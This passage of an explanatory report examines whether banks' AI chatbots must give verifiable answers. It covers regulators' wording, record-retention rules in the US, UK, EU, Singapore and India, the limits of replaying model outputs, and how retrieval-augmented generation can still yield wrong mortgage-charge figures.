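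Auditability is broader than any of these. A system is auditable if someone independent of the people who run it can examine its records and controls. A chatbot's auditor would want traces, stored answers and the versions of the tariff, and would probably test a sample. A bank could pass such an audit even if customers had no practical way to check the chatbot's individual answers.

### The words regulators use

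Regulators use "explainable" and "auditable" far more often than "verifiable", and mostly in documents that do not bind banks.

Mills uses "verifiability" for something that future models may improve. The review describes neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a trained model with formal rules or logic, as offering "more explainable and verifiable reasoning". This is a forecast and sets no standard for a bank's chatbot today. The passages closest to such a standard use other words. Mills wrote that a model may give a customer incorrect information or misread a policy term, and that a firm may be unable to show why anyone should rely on a result. In regulated activity, Mills added, a useful answer is not enough "if the basis for it cannot be reconstructed". This phrase follows an example of a firm that must show why it treated one customer differently from another, so Mills may have had decisions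 in mind more than answers about charges, but the wording covers both.

The review also calls for "auditable records" so that customers can challenge outcomes and obtain redress, and for "explainability where needed". The qualification is sensible, since a customer asking about a repayment charge needs the tariff and has little use for an explanation of how the model works. The review raises tracing mainly as a concern, because Mills expects that AI will make it harder to trace decisions and accountability.

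The review has no legal force of its own, and Mills left the decision on its recommendations to the FCA's board and executive. The seven priority recommendations cover matters such as the limits of the FCA's remit, AI tools for supervisors and coordination between regulators. None of them is specifically about whether someone can check a chatbot's answer. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm, will stay as they are. The law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

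Singapore has gone further towards formal expectations. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the policy, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, lists generative AI and AI agents among the forms covered, so a bank's generative chatbot is within their scope.

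The main expectations, as summarised in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), are that institutions should:

- strengthen oversight of AI risks, with clear accountabilities
- identify, assess and manage those risks across the life cycle of an AI system
- manage the risks of AI from third parties
- apply the guidelines in proportion to risk

None of these requires that a customer or anyone else be able to check an answer. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary of the November 2025 draft, lists more relevant terms, including explainability, human oversight and auditability, among the areas that need appropriate controls. MAS's December 2024 paper on good practice had already encouraged banks to attend to "reproducibility and auditability" when they develop AI, according to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*. Reproducibility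 means that someone can run a system again and get the same result. This helps a reviewer see how an error arose, but a chatbot can still give the same wrong answer of £1,800 every time.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the parts of the MAS guidelines on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability on 7 October 2028. Controls on explainability and auditability appear to be in the later group, which would give banks almost two years to put them in place. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* described the draft as setting out "high-level supervisory expectations", and the final text does the same. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, but MAS may consider a breach when it assesses how risky a bank is.

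India's nearest equivalent is *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually known as FREE-AI, a report by a committee that the Reserve Bank of India set up. Two of the seven principles, or "sutras", that the committee proposed bear on checking: "Accountability" and "Understandable by Design". Under the second, the committee wanted firms to disclose their use of AI and understand the outcomes of the systems they deploy. This principle is mainly about the bank's understanding, and a bank can understand its chatbot even if its customers have no way to check a reply. The committee also recommended risk-based audits of AI systems. Its recommendations do not bind anyone until the Reserve Bank turns them into directions.

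The most detailed official work on explainability is *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), from the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors worldwide. It found that existing guidelines on model risk seldom mention explainability by name. Supervisors instead infer that models must be explainable from requirements on documentation, validation and oversight, which a bank could hardly meet with a model it did not understand. The paper also warns that techniques for explaining complex models can be inaccurate or unstable, and suggests that supervisors might accept a less explainable model that performs better if the bank adds other safeguards. The paper presents its authors' views and is not a supervisory standard.

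If nobody can reliably explain why a large language model wrote a sentence, an obvious safeguard is to check the sentence against the bank's tariff instead. This check doesn't depend on progress in explaining models.

None of these four bodies of work contains a rule that a bank must be able to verify each answer its chatbot gives. That requirement, even more than explainability, has to be inferred from other duties. A bank that must give accurate information, monitor its communications and deal with complaints will struggle to do any of them if it can't establish whether an answer was right. The inference is strong but has a practical limit. A customer who received the correct figure without a source would have little to complain about, and a supervisor who objected would have to point to a failure of testing, records or oversight.

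### The argument for an added source, record or check

The inference can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A bank answers for what its chatbot tells customers.
2. The bank can show that an answer was accurate only if someone can check the answer against a source.
3. The text a model writes carries no dependable mark of whether a source supports it.
4. Generated answers therefore need an added source, record or check, even when they are true.

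Each premise is open to objection, and so is the step to the conclusion.

### Whether the bank answers for its chatbot

The duties on accuracy mean that this premise holds for the bank's own chatbot, even if a supplier built it. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that Singapore's institutions will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop or operate. Mills takes the same view of UK firms that rely on outside models. Where the law excuses a bank that took reasonable care, the bank will still need evidence of that care.

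The premise is weaker when a customer asks about the bank using a tool other than the bank's own chatbot. In the Mills survey, about 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, though few realised that the formal routes to redress would not apply. A bank isn't responsible for what such a tool makes up about its mortgages. But some financial firms have built apps that work inside ChatGPT, and Mills points out that customers may not know whether the financial firm, the model's developer or the platform is responsible for what happens there. If the bank's app supplied the right tariff and the outside model misread it, each company could argue that it wasn't responsible, and both would need a record of what their systems exchanged.

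### Whether accuracy needs a source

Some regulators judge firms largely by results across many customers, and Mills describes the FCA's approach as based on outcomes. A bank might therefore argue that it can use low complaint numbers and many satisfied customers to show that its chatbot is accurate, without checking particular answers.

Complaints and satisfaction surveys are poor measures of a chatbot's accuracy because customers may not notice a wrong answer and may be pleased with it. A better way to measure accuracy across many customers is to draw a random sample of answers and mark each one right or wrong. The reviewer has to compare each answer with the tariff and the account record, so this method also needs sources.

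Sampling can also miss many errors. Suppose the bank reviews 1,000 randomly chosen answers and finds no mistakes. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. (If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 1,000 answers is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003.) If the chatbot gives a million answers a year, up to 3,000 of them could be wrong. A supervisor might reasonably accept such a result for the chatbot as a whole, but a customer couldn't use it to determine whether the answer they received was right.

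A bank cannot show that a disputed answer was probably right by pointing to its chatbot's overall accuracy, because customers who complain are not a random sample. Suppose a chatbot gives a million customers one answer each, and 999,000 of the answers are correct. One in ten of the 1,000 customers with a wrong answer complains, which makes 100 complaints. One in 10,000 of the others complains by mistake, which adds about 100 more. The chatbot is right 99.9% of the time, yet about half of the complaints are justified. An ombudsman who relied on overall accuracy would wrongly reject the justified complaints.

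The premise should also be limited to factual answers. A bank can show that a particular factual answer was accurate only by comparing it with a source, but some useful replies have no source that could settle them. The answer to "Should I repay now or keep the savings?" depends on the customer's plans and on future interest rates, so no document contains it. The factual parts of the reply, such as the charge and the current rate, can still have sources.

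### Whether the text shows that it is supported

A supported sentence and an invented one can look identical, as the mortgage answers do. Researchers have found that the token probabilities behind a sentence have some relation to whether it is true. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found that, before the later rounds of training that prepare a model for use, GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. The match was much worse after that training.

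Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped a model's answers by meaning and measured how widely they were spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability of an answer with meaning *c*. *H* is zero if every answer means the same thing and grows as the answers disagree more. High values were a useful sign that an answer might be invented. But the method is aimed at answers that vary arbitrarily and doesn't catch errors that a model makes consistently.

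In the mortgage example, the invented probabilities at a temperature of 1 were 50%, 30% and 20%, so *H* is about 1.03. That is close to 1.10, the maximum for three answers, which is a strong warning. At a temperature of 0.2, the model gives £1,800 about 92% of the time and *H* falls to 0.31. The answer is still wrong, but the model now appears fairly sure of it. A bank that uses a low temperature for customers would need to run this test at a higher one, and the test would still miss an outdated charge that the model had learned thoroughly.

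If a bank sent 10,000 answers that each had a 95% chance of being right, about 500 would be wrong, and even perfectly calibrated confidence scores would not show which. The scores would also measure only the chance that an answer is true, but the bank needs to know whether the current tariff supports it.

Mills suggests that a neuro-symbolic model that could show its own reasoning might one day remove the need for separate tools to check its output. Mills still expects firms to need audit trails and oversight. Even perfect reasoning from last year's tariff would produce the outdated figure of £1,800. For now, confidence scores are a sensible way to decide which answers to check first, but they are not dependable enough to replace the check.

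### Whether staff show that the conclusion asks too much

Bank staff answer questions by telephone without citing a source, and few people think this makes telephone banking unacceptable. If a clerk can just say "£3,600", it seems unfair to demand a source from a chatbot, particularly one that makes fewer mistakes.

Bank clerks often quote a charge by telephone without citing a source, which is a good reason to doubt that every answer needs a citation. Their answers are still usually more verifiable than they sound. The clerk normally reads the charge from a screen that the bank maintains, and a manager can later ask where the figure came from. Many banks also record calls, so even though the customer can't check the answer on hearing it, the bank or an ombudsman can later compare it with that day's tariff. A chatbot would meet the same standard if it kept a copy of each reply and the version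 of the tariff it relied on, and software can do this more cheaply and completely than a call centre can.

A clerk who can't find the charge will often say so and put the caller on hold, but a language model can give a figure without having the tariff. That answer may read the same as one based on the tariff. The bank therefore has more reason with a chatbot than with a clerk to confirm that the answer was based on a source.

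A bank can't limit sources and checks to false answers, because nobody knows which answers are false until someone has checked. It can concentrate them on the answers that matter most. If a chatbot gets a branch's opening hours wrong, the customer makes a wasted trip, so occasional sampling is probably enough for such answers. Singapore's guidelines allow for this by recommending that institutions act in proportion to risk, and Mills would concentrate controls on consequential decisions and consider whether an action can be reversed.

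A bank therefore need not cite a source in every answer. But for any factual answer that could cost a customer money, it should at least be able to produce the answer it gave and the dated document that supports it. A bank whose chatbot answers such questions from training alone, and keeps no record, would fail this test even if every answer were right. Whether the bank should also check an answer before sending it, or show the customer the supporting passage, depends on the stakes. The case for these steps is strong for the mortgage customer, who may be unable to undo the repayment.

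## Records that let an answer be checked later

A bank can produce an old answer only if it kept a copy. Whether the law requires it to keep one depends mainly on the type of firm and the subject of the customer's question. Securities firms face the strictest rules. A bank answering mortgage questions has more freedom, and no US rule clearly requires it to keep every such conversation.

### US brokerage firms

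Banks are not usually broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. But many large banking groups own one, and that firm's chatbot comes under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule, published online by the US government in the eCFR as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a broker-dealer to keep all communications it receives, and copies of all those it sends, that relate to its "business as such". It must keep them for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

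The rule also requires a firm to store electronic records in one of two ways. The firm can use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time, so that it can recreate the original, or it can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase. Either way, it must be able to produce a record immediately when examiners ask. These conditions would matter in a dispute about a chatbot's answer, because the firm's stored copy would be weak evidence against a customer's screenshot if the firm could edit it without leaving a trace.

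The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees broker-dealers, also has rules on supervising communications. In a 2024 FAQ answer, FINRA explained that a chatbot's messages may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on the type and number of recipients. A written message sent to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, so a reply that a model writes for one customer probably qualifies. A stored reply that thousands of customers receive word for word looks more like a retail communication. Firms need written procedures for reviewing correspondence, but they don't have to review every item before sending it.

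For retail communications, FINRA's rules also require the firm to record the source of any statistical table, chart or illustration. This is the closest these rules come to requiring a firm to keep the evidence behind an answer, but it doesn't cover an ordinary sentence about a charge.

It is less clear whether the text that goes into a model is a record. In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan give arguments on both sides for employees' use of AI tools at work. A firm could argue that a prompt is a command to software, like a search query, and that drafting an internal policy isn't part of its "business as such". The opposing argument is that the exchange reads like correspondence, goes to an outside company, and may be the best evidence of how the firm reached a decision. Diamond and Sheridan found that neither the SEC nor FINRA had settled the question.

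The case for keeping a customer's conversation with a chatbot is much stronger, because the firm is communicating with a customer. Diamond and Sheridan point out that FINRA holds a firm to the same rules whether a person or software wrote its messages. The case is again doubtful for material the customer never sees, such as the firm's hidden instructions to the model and the documents the firm gave it. A firm could keep every message, and arguably satisfy the rule on communications, without recording which document the model used.

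FINRA's guidance goes further than its rules. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, suggests storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when. FINRA says firms "may want to consider" these steps, so a firm that skips them hasn't broken a rule. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's commentary, described the suggestions as much more specific than the previous year's report. In the next edition, published in December 2026, FINRA warned that limited auditability can add to the risks of AI agents and suggested detailed activity logs, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026). A quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

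No retention rule has yet been written for AI, but the existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work, according to a July 2026 panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers described in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). A technology company that sells to the financial industry convened the panel, so its members had some interest in stressing the risk.

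The existing rules may become looser. In October 2025 the industry association SIFMA asked the SEC to update them in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*. The SEC's July 2026 agenda listed changes to Rule 17a-4 as "deregulatory", according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. The law firm also noted that the rule has used the phrase "business as such" since 1961 without defining it. In February 2026 a brokerage firm failed to persuade a federal court in Illinois that the phrase was too vague to enforce. From 2022, the SEC and FINRA imposed more than $1.1 billion in penalties on firms that failed to keep business messages, mostly from unapproved apps. Diamond and Sheridan think large penalties over AI records are unlikely under the SEC's current leadership, but firms have to decide now what to keep, and examiners may review those records under later leadership.

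### US consumer banking law

If the bank in the mortgage example were American, narrower rules would apply. Most of them require a bank to keep evidence that it complied with a particular law, not a record of everything it told its customers. Regulation Z, on consumer credit, generally requires the bank to keep this evidence for two years, and longer for some mortgage documents. Regulation E, on electronic payments, also requires two years. Regulation B, on discrimination in lending, requires a bank to keep a consumer's credit application and related information for 25 months after it tells the applicant its decision. A bank could therefore have to keep a chat in which a customer applies for a loan or reports an unauthorised payment, but often wouldn't have to keep one in which a customer asks a general question about a charge.

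Regulation X, on mortgage servicing, comes closest to covering the customer's question. Companies that collect mortgage payments (servicers), except small ones, must keep records of what they did on each loan account. They must also be able to assemble a file within five days, including any staff notes on communications with the borrower. A chatbot transcript may not count as a staff note, but a cautious bank would include it anyway.

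The company can discard these records one year after the borrower pays off the loan. In the mortgage example, that year starts when the customer makes the repayment that the chatbot described wrongly. The CFPB can generally sue up to three years after it discovers a violation, so a bank that kept records only for the legal minimum might no longer have them to defend itself.

### Investment and general record rules in the EU and the UK

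The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, requires firms to record telephone calls and electronic communications connected with clients' orders, even if no trade follows. Firms must keep the records for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. The FCA has equivalent rules in Britain. Banks that provide investment services must therefore keep a chat in which a customer asks to sell shares, though these rules don't require them to keep a chat about a mortgage.

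A more general FCA rule does apply to the mortgage chat. It requires a firm to keep orderly records of its business that are sufficient for the FCA to monitor whether the firm complies with its duties. The rule sets no fixed period for ordinary banking, but FCA guidance advises firms to keep records for as long as they are relevant to the purpose they were made for. If a customer complains, the bank must keep a record of the complaint and how it was handled for three years, or five if the complaint concerns MiFID investment business. This duty doesn't help anyone check the chatbot's answer if the bank deleted the conversation before the complaint arrived.

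The ombudsman's time limits are a better guide to how long a UK bank needs to keep its chat records. A customer can generally complain up to six years after the event or three years after they knew, or should have known, that they had reason to complain, whichever is later. Someone who overpaid because of a wrong answer may not notice for years.

Data protection law sets an upper limit on retention, because an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as it needs them. Dealing with possible complaints is a legitimate reason to keep a conversation for six years, but keeping every conversation forever in case it proved useful would be much harder to justify.

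| Rule | Who it covers | What the firm keeps | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Communications about the business | 3 years |
| Regulations Z and E | US consumer lenders and payment providers | Evidence of compliance | Usually 2 years |
| Regulation B | US lenders | Consumers' credit applications and related information | 25 months after the decision |
| Regulation X | Larger US mortgage servicers | Records of actions on the loan | 1 year after payoff or transfer |
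| MiFID II and UK equivalent | Firms providing investment services | Communications about client orders | 5 years, or 7 on request |
| FCA general rule | UK financial firms | Orderly records of the business | None fixed for ordinary banking |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Automatic logs | 6 months |

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only law in the table written for AI, and its logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. Its developer and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

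An ordinary customer service chatbot usually falls outside these duties because the Act classifies systems by their intended use. In banking, the main high-risk use is assessing people's creditworthiness or giving them credit scores. A chatbot that explains an early repayment charge does neither. If the bank also used it to ask about a customer's income and judge whether to lend, that function would probably be high-risk and need logs.

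The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and EU legislators agreed on in 2026, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the Act's list. The Act's main rule for ordinary chatbots still applies from 2 August 2026. It requires that people be told they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious, but it doesn't require the bank to keep a record of the conversation.

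### What the UK ombudsman asks for

In its response to the Mills Review, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) described what it needs from firms. The response is dated February, and A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI* (2026) reported its publication in April. The service was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI. This may be because chatbots have done little harm so far, or because customers don't notice wrong answers or don't know that software wrote them.

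The service asked the FCA to make clear that it expects firms to give both the ombudsman and the customer "a clear rationale on how AI contributed to an outcome". It also asked for clarity on record-keeping, how customers can reach a person, and disputes with no human involved, such as one between a customer's AI agent and a bank's chatbot. These are requests to the FCA and don't bind any bank.

For an answer about a charge, a bank could meet the first request by showing that its chatbot received last year's tariff and took the £1,800 figure from it. A bank with only the transcript would have to guess why the chatbot gave that figure.

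Customers' use of AI is another reason to keep good records. From a small early sample, the service estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. It had seen submissions citing nonexistent laws and past decisions, and some professional representatives had sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. A customer who uses an AI tool to write a complaint could also accidentally misquote the bank's chatbot. The bank's copy of the conversation would show what the chatbot said, which would protect the bank against a misquotation and the customer if the chatbot was wrong.

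### What a complete record holds

Suppose a bank kept only the visible conversation, in which its chatbot told a mortgage customer, "The early repayment charge is £1,800." The correct charge was £3,600. The bank can see that the answer was wrong but not why, because several different failures would produce the same transcript. The bank's system may have supplied the model with last year's tariff. It may have supplied the current tariff, but the model misread it or used a figure from its training instead. Or it may have supplied nothing, and the model may have generated a number that happened to match the old charge.

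Each cause needs its own remedy. If the file was old, the bank should replace it and contact everyone who received an answer based on it. If the model had the current tariff but didn't use it, replacing files won't help, and answers about other charges may be wrong too. The cause also helps determine whether the bank took reasonable care.

A record that could settle the matter would hold the following:

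| What the bank keeps | What it shows about the £1,800 |
|---|---|
| The question and earlier messages, with times | Whether the customer asked about this loan and full repayment |
| The bank's instructions to the model | Whether they told it to use only the supplied tariff |
| The passages supplied, with document versions, and the account data | Whether it had last year's tariff, the current one or none, and the right balance |
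| The exact model version and settings | Which model wrote the answer, and how much chance affected its wording |
| The checker's results, if the bank uses one | Whether software flagged the figure, and what happened next |
| The text as the customer saw it | Whether the figure, link or warning changed before display |

If the model writes a placeholder for the bank's database to fill, a log of the model's output will contain the placeholder, not the figure the customer saw. If the database supplied a wrong figure, the error would not appear in that log.

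Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, built a logging system for financial tasks that recorded each prompt and response, the model's settings, and the version of the document collection. Their code also computed a hash of each output, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the text. A bank that stored the hash separately could later show that nobody had edited its copy of the output.

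Storage costs are a weak reason to keep less. If each record were 50 kilobytes, a million of them would need 50 gigabytes, less than the storage in most new phones. The bank can also store each version of the tariff once and link every record to it. Privacy is a stronger reason, because a complete record can include the customer's balance and anything else the customer typed. The bank can reduce that risk by limiting who can open the records and setting a date to delete them.

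Even a complete record may leave the cause of an error uncertain. If the model had the current tariff and still wrote £1,800, the record shows that the tariff didn't support the answer, but not why the model wrote it.

### Why replay can fail

Replay means running a recorded question again to reproduce the original answer. If replay always worked, a bank could keep only the inputs and regenerate answers when needed. Rule 17a-4 allows something similar for the reports that broker-dealers use to look for unusual activity in customers' accounts. A firm may regenerate such a report on request instead of storing it, but if its system has changed too much to do so, it must produce the original parameters. The rule makes no such allowance for messages to customers, and there are good technical reasons not to allow it.

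Sampling, the partly random choice of each token at any temperature above zero, is the simplest reason a replay can differ. In the mortgage example, the model answered £4,000 only about 1% of the time at a temperature of 0.2. Suppose a customer complains about being told £4,000, and the bank, which kept no copy, asks the question again ten times. There is about a 91% chance that £4,000 won't appear, and the bank might wrongly conclude that the customer made it up. Some systems let the bank fix the seed, a number that determines the random choices, but this reproduces the answer only if everything else stays the same.

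Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, but answers can still vary because providers save money by processing many customers' questions together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the service is. Batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and that order can affect the result because computers round as they go. For example, a machine that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because it would round away each 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores ranks higher. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too.

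Providers may also update a model without changing the name the bank uses to call it, or retire the old version, which no setting can then restore. Faults can also be temporary. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a September 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic that a software error had caused random anomalies in its Claude models' output, but only at certain batch sizes. A replay after the repair would not have reproduced them.

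The bank's own data also change. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents in finance, notes that running an agent again on changed data answers a different question from running it on saved data. If the customer's balance has since fallen to £190,000, the correct charge is now £3,420. A replay that looked up the live balance and gave that figure would not show whether the original answer was correct.

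### Measurements of consistency

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, demonstrated the batching problem in 2025. It gave a model with 235 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. The company then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers matched. The change made the system slower, but it showed that a large model can give consistent answers at zero temperature.

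Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, ran the main study on financial tasks. They tested five models on three tasks at two temperatures, with 16 runs in each condition, for a total of 480 runs. The task closest to a customer's question about a tariff used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from documents and the model answers from them. The documents were the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. The table shows how often the answers were identical, character for character.

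| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.3% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56.3% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The other tasks were writing database queries and writing short client messages in a fixed format. At both temperatures, four of the five models wrote identical queries every time, and three wrote identical messages every time. Both tasks leave a model less freedom in its wording, so a bank that wants reproducible answers could have the model fill in a set form.

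The results at a temperature of 0.2 are the most relevant to banks, because one bank in the Hong Kong trials chose a range that includes 0.2 for product questions. No model in the study reproduced its document-based answers every time at that setting. A bank using similar settings can expect many replays to produce a different answer from the original, even when nothing has gone wrong.

The figures don't show how often the facts changed, because "The charge is £3,600" and "You would pay £3,600" would count as different answers. A separate measure covered changes in citations and numbers, but it allowed numbers to differ by up to 5%. That tolerance may suit company accounts, but charges of £3,600 and £3,700 would count as the same.

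The samples were also small. Even when all 16 runs were identical, the study's 95% confidence interval for the true rate extended down to about 81%. For Qwen at a temperature of 0.2, the rate was 56.3% with one request at a time, 93.8% with four at once and 56.3% again with sixteen, which shows how unstable such figures can be.

Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that small models are better suited to regulated work and that models become less consistent as they get larger. The evidence for this is thin. Each model ran on only one provider's system, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of the software running the model. GPT-OSS-120B also has a different internal design from the small models. The Thinking Machines result, which the paper cites, suggests that better engineering can fix much of the inconsistency. One of the two top performers, Granite, is IBM's own model.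 The study also didn't compare the models' accuracy, so a bank that chose a small model for its consistency might get more wrong answers.

How reproducible a system appears also depends on what researchers compare. *Replayable Financial Agents* repeated two simulated financial workflows with AI agents and compared the runs by final decision, by the tools used, and by the order of their use. Two runs might reach the same decision with different tools, or with the same tools in a different order, so calling a system "reproducible" means little until the bank specifies what has to match.

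### What replay adds to a stored record

A stored record is the only reliable evidence of what the chatbot told a customer. Replaying the conversation can help the bank find out why the chatbot gave that answer and how many other customers may have received the same one.

Suppose the record shows that the chatbot had last year's tariff when it answered £1,800. The old file is the likely cause, but the model might have learned the same figure in training. The record alone can't settle this, so the bank can run the question 100 times with the old tariff and 100 times with the current one, keeping everything else the same. If the usual answer changes from £1,800 to £3,600, the old file probably caused the error. If it stays at £1,800, replacing the file won't be enough. The bank needs the record to run this test because it must use the original instructions, passages and balance. The new answers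 don't have to match the original exactly, since the bank is comparing how often each figure appears.

Repeated runs can also show whether an error was rare or common. If £4,000 appears in one run in 100, the bank should search its stored conversations for other customers who received the same figure. It can repeat the test after a repair to see whether the error has become less common.

Even perfect replay doesn't show that an answer is true, because a chatbot can repeat the same wrong figure every time. Khatchadourian and Franco write that they measured "repeatability, not correctness". *Replayable Financial Agents* also treats agreement between runs separately from whether the evidence supports the output. But if the chatbot had last year's tariff, its answer of £1,800 would be supported by that evidence and still be wrong. A reviewer would find the error only by comparing the answer with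 the tariff in force on the day the customer asked.

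## Grounding answers in the bank's own documents

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a bank can have a model answer from passages of the bank's own documents rather than from what the model learned in training. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, describes RAG as the standard design for financial AI. RAG removes some causes of false answers but introduces a few new ones.

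### From the tariff to the answer

Suppose that the mortgage customer asks a RAG chatbot about repaying the whole £200,000 loan, for which the correct charge is £3,600.

Before the customer types anything, the software splits the bank's documents into short passages, because a model can take in only so much text and a search works better on a paragraph than on a whole booklet. This can separate an exception from its rule. If one paragraph of the tariff sets the 2% charge and the next grants the free allowance, the search may return only the first, and the model will calculate £4,000. The HKMA's report on its sandbox trials describes splitting documents at their clauses instead of after a fixed number of characters. That helps only if the rule and its exception are in the same clause.

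Tables can also lead to wrong answers. A tariff might list mortgages down the side and the years of the fixed-rate period across the top. Software that extracts the text without the layout can lose the link between each percentage and its mortgage and year, so the model may pick a rate from the neighbouring column. Several banks in the Hong Kong trials converted their data into formats that keep rows and columns intact.

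The software then builds an index. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector *q* and compares it with the vector *d* of each passage:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show a weakness of this method. Suppose the question is (3, 4), the current tariff is (4, 3), last year's tariff is (3.9, 3) and a passage on personal loans is (5, 0). The current tariff scores 0.960, last year's 0.963 and the personal loan passage 0.600. The search correctly ranks the personal loan passage last, but it puts the old tariff first, because the two tariffs cover the same subject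 and differ in little more than a rate. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. It also cites a test in which a system that tracked document versions was right 90% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RAG.

The search can also miss the right passage. Some systems match keywords, and a request to "clear my home loan" shares no keyword with a page headed "Early repayment charges". Searching by meaning should handle that request better, but it isn't always the better method. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested two search methods with four models in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* On questions about the GDPR, 20% of GPT-5's answers contained an unsupported claim with keyword search and 36% with search by meaning. On questions about a national civil code, a small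 Llama model did worse with keyword search (46%) than with search by meaning (32%).

Next, the software ranks the passages and gives the model only the top few. If the limit is five and the passage with the current tariff ranks sixth, the model never receives it. The order of those five can also matter. *SoK* (2026), a review of RAG research, points out that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

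The model then writes the reply from the bank's instructions, the passages, the customer's balance and the question, but the way it generates text doesn't confine it to the passages. A sample instruction in the HKMA report tells a chatbot that it "may only use the product information provided below". Even with that instruction, the model might add that the bank waives the charge for customers who are moving house, because some lenders do and the claim appears in its training text. The risk is greater when the passages don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models were less likely to decline to answer when they had documents, and often made something up when those documents were insufficient.

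Finally, the software returns the answer, perhaps with a link to the source. If staff have edited the linked page since the bank indexed it, the customer may see different text from what the model used. Even a correct link doesn't prove that the linked passage supports the sentence beside it.

### The groundedness score

The usual way to measure whether a model kept to its passages is to break the answer into separate factual claims and check each one:

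groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the chatbot had the current tariff and the customer's balance, and replied: "You can repay £20,000 free. We charge 2% on the other £180,000, which comes to £3,600. We waive the charge if you are moving house." The reply makes five claims: the free amount, the rate, the amount it applies to, the total, and the waiver. The tariff and the balance support the first four but not the waiver, so the score is 80%.

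The score depends on how the reviewer counts claims. A reviewer who treated "2% on the other £180,000" as one claim would get 3/4, or 75%. The £3,600 is harder to score because no document contains that figure. It should count as supported, since it can be calculated from the tariff and the balance, but a reviewer who only searched for the number would mark it as unsupported. A bank needs written rules for such cases before it can compare scores from month to month.

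The score also counts all claims equally, although the one about the waiver could cost this customer £3,600. If the chatbot added two harmless true statements from the tariff, the score would rise to 6/7, or about 86%, and the customer would still believe the waiver exists.

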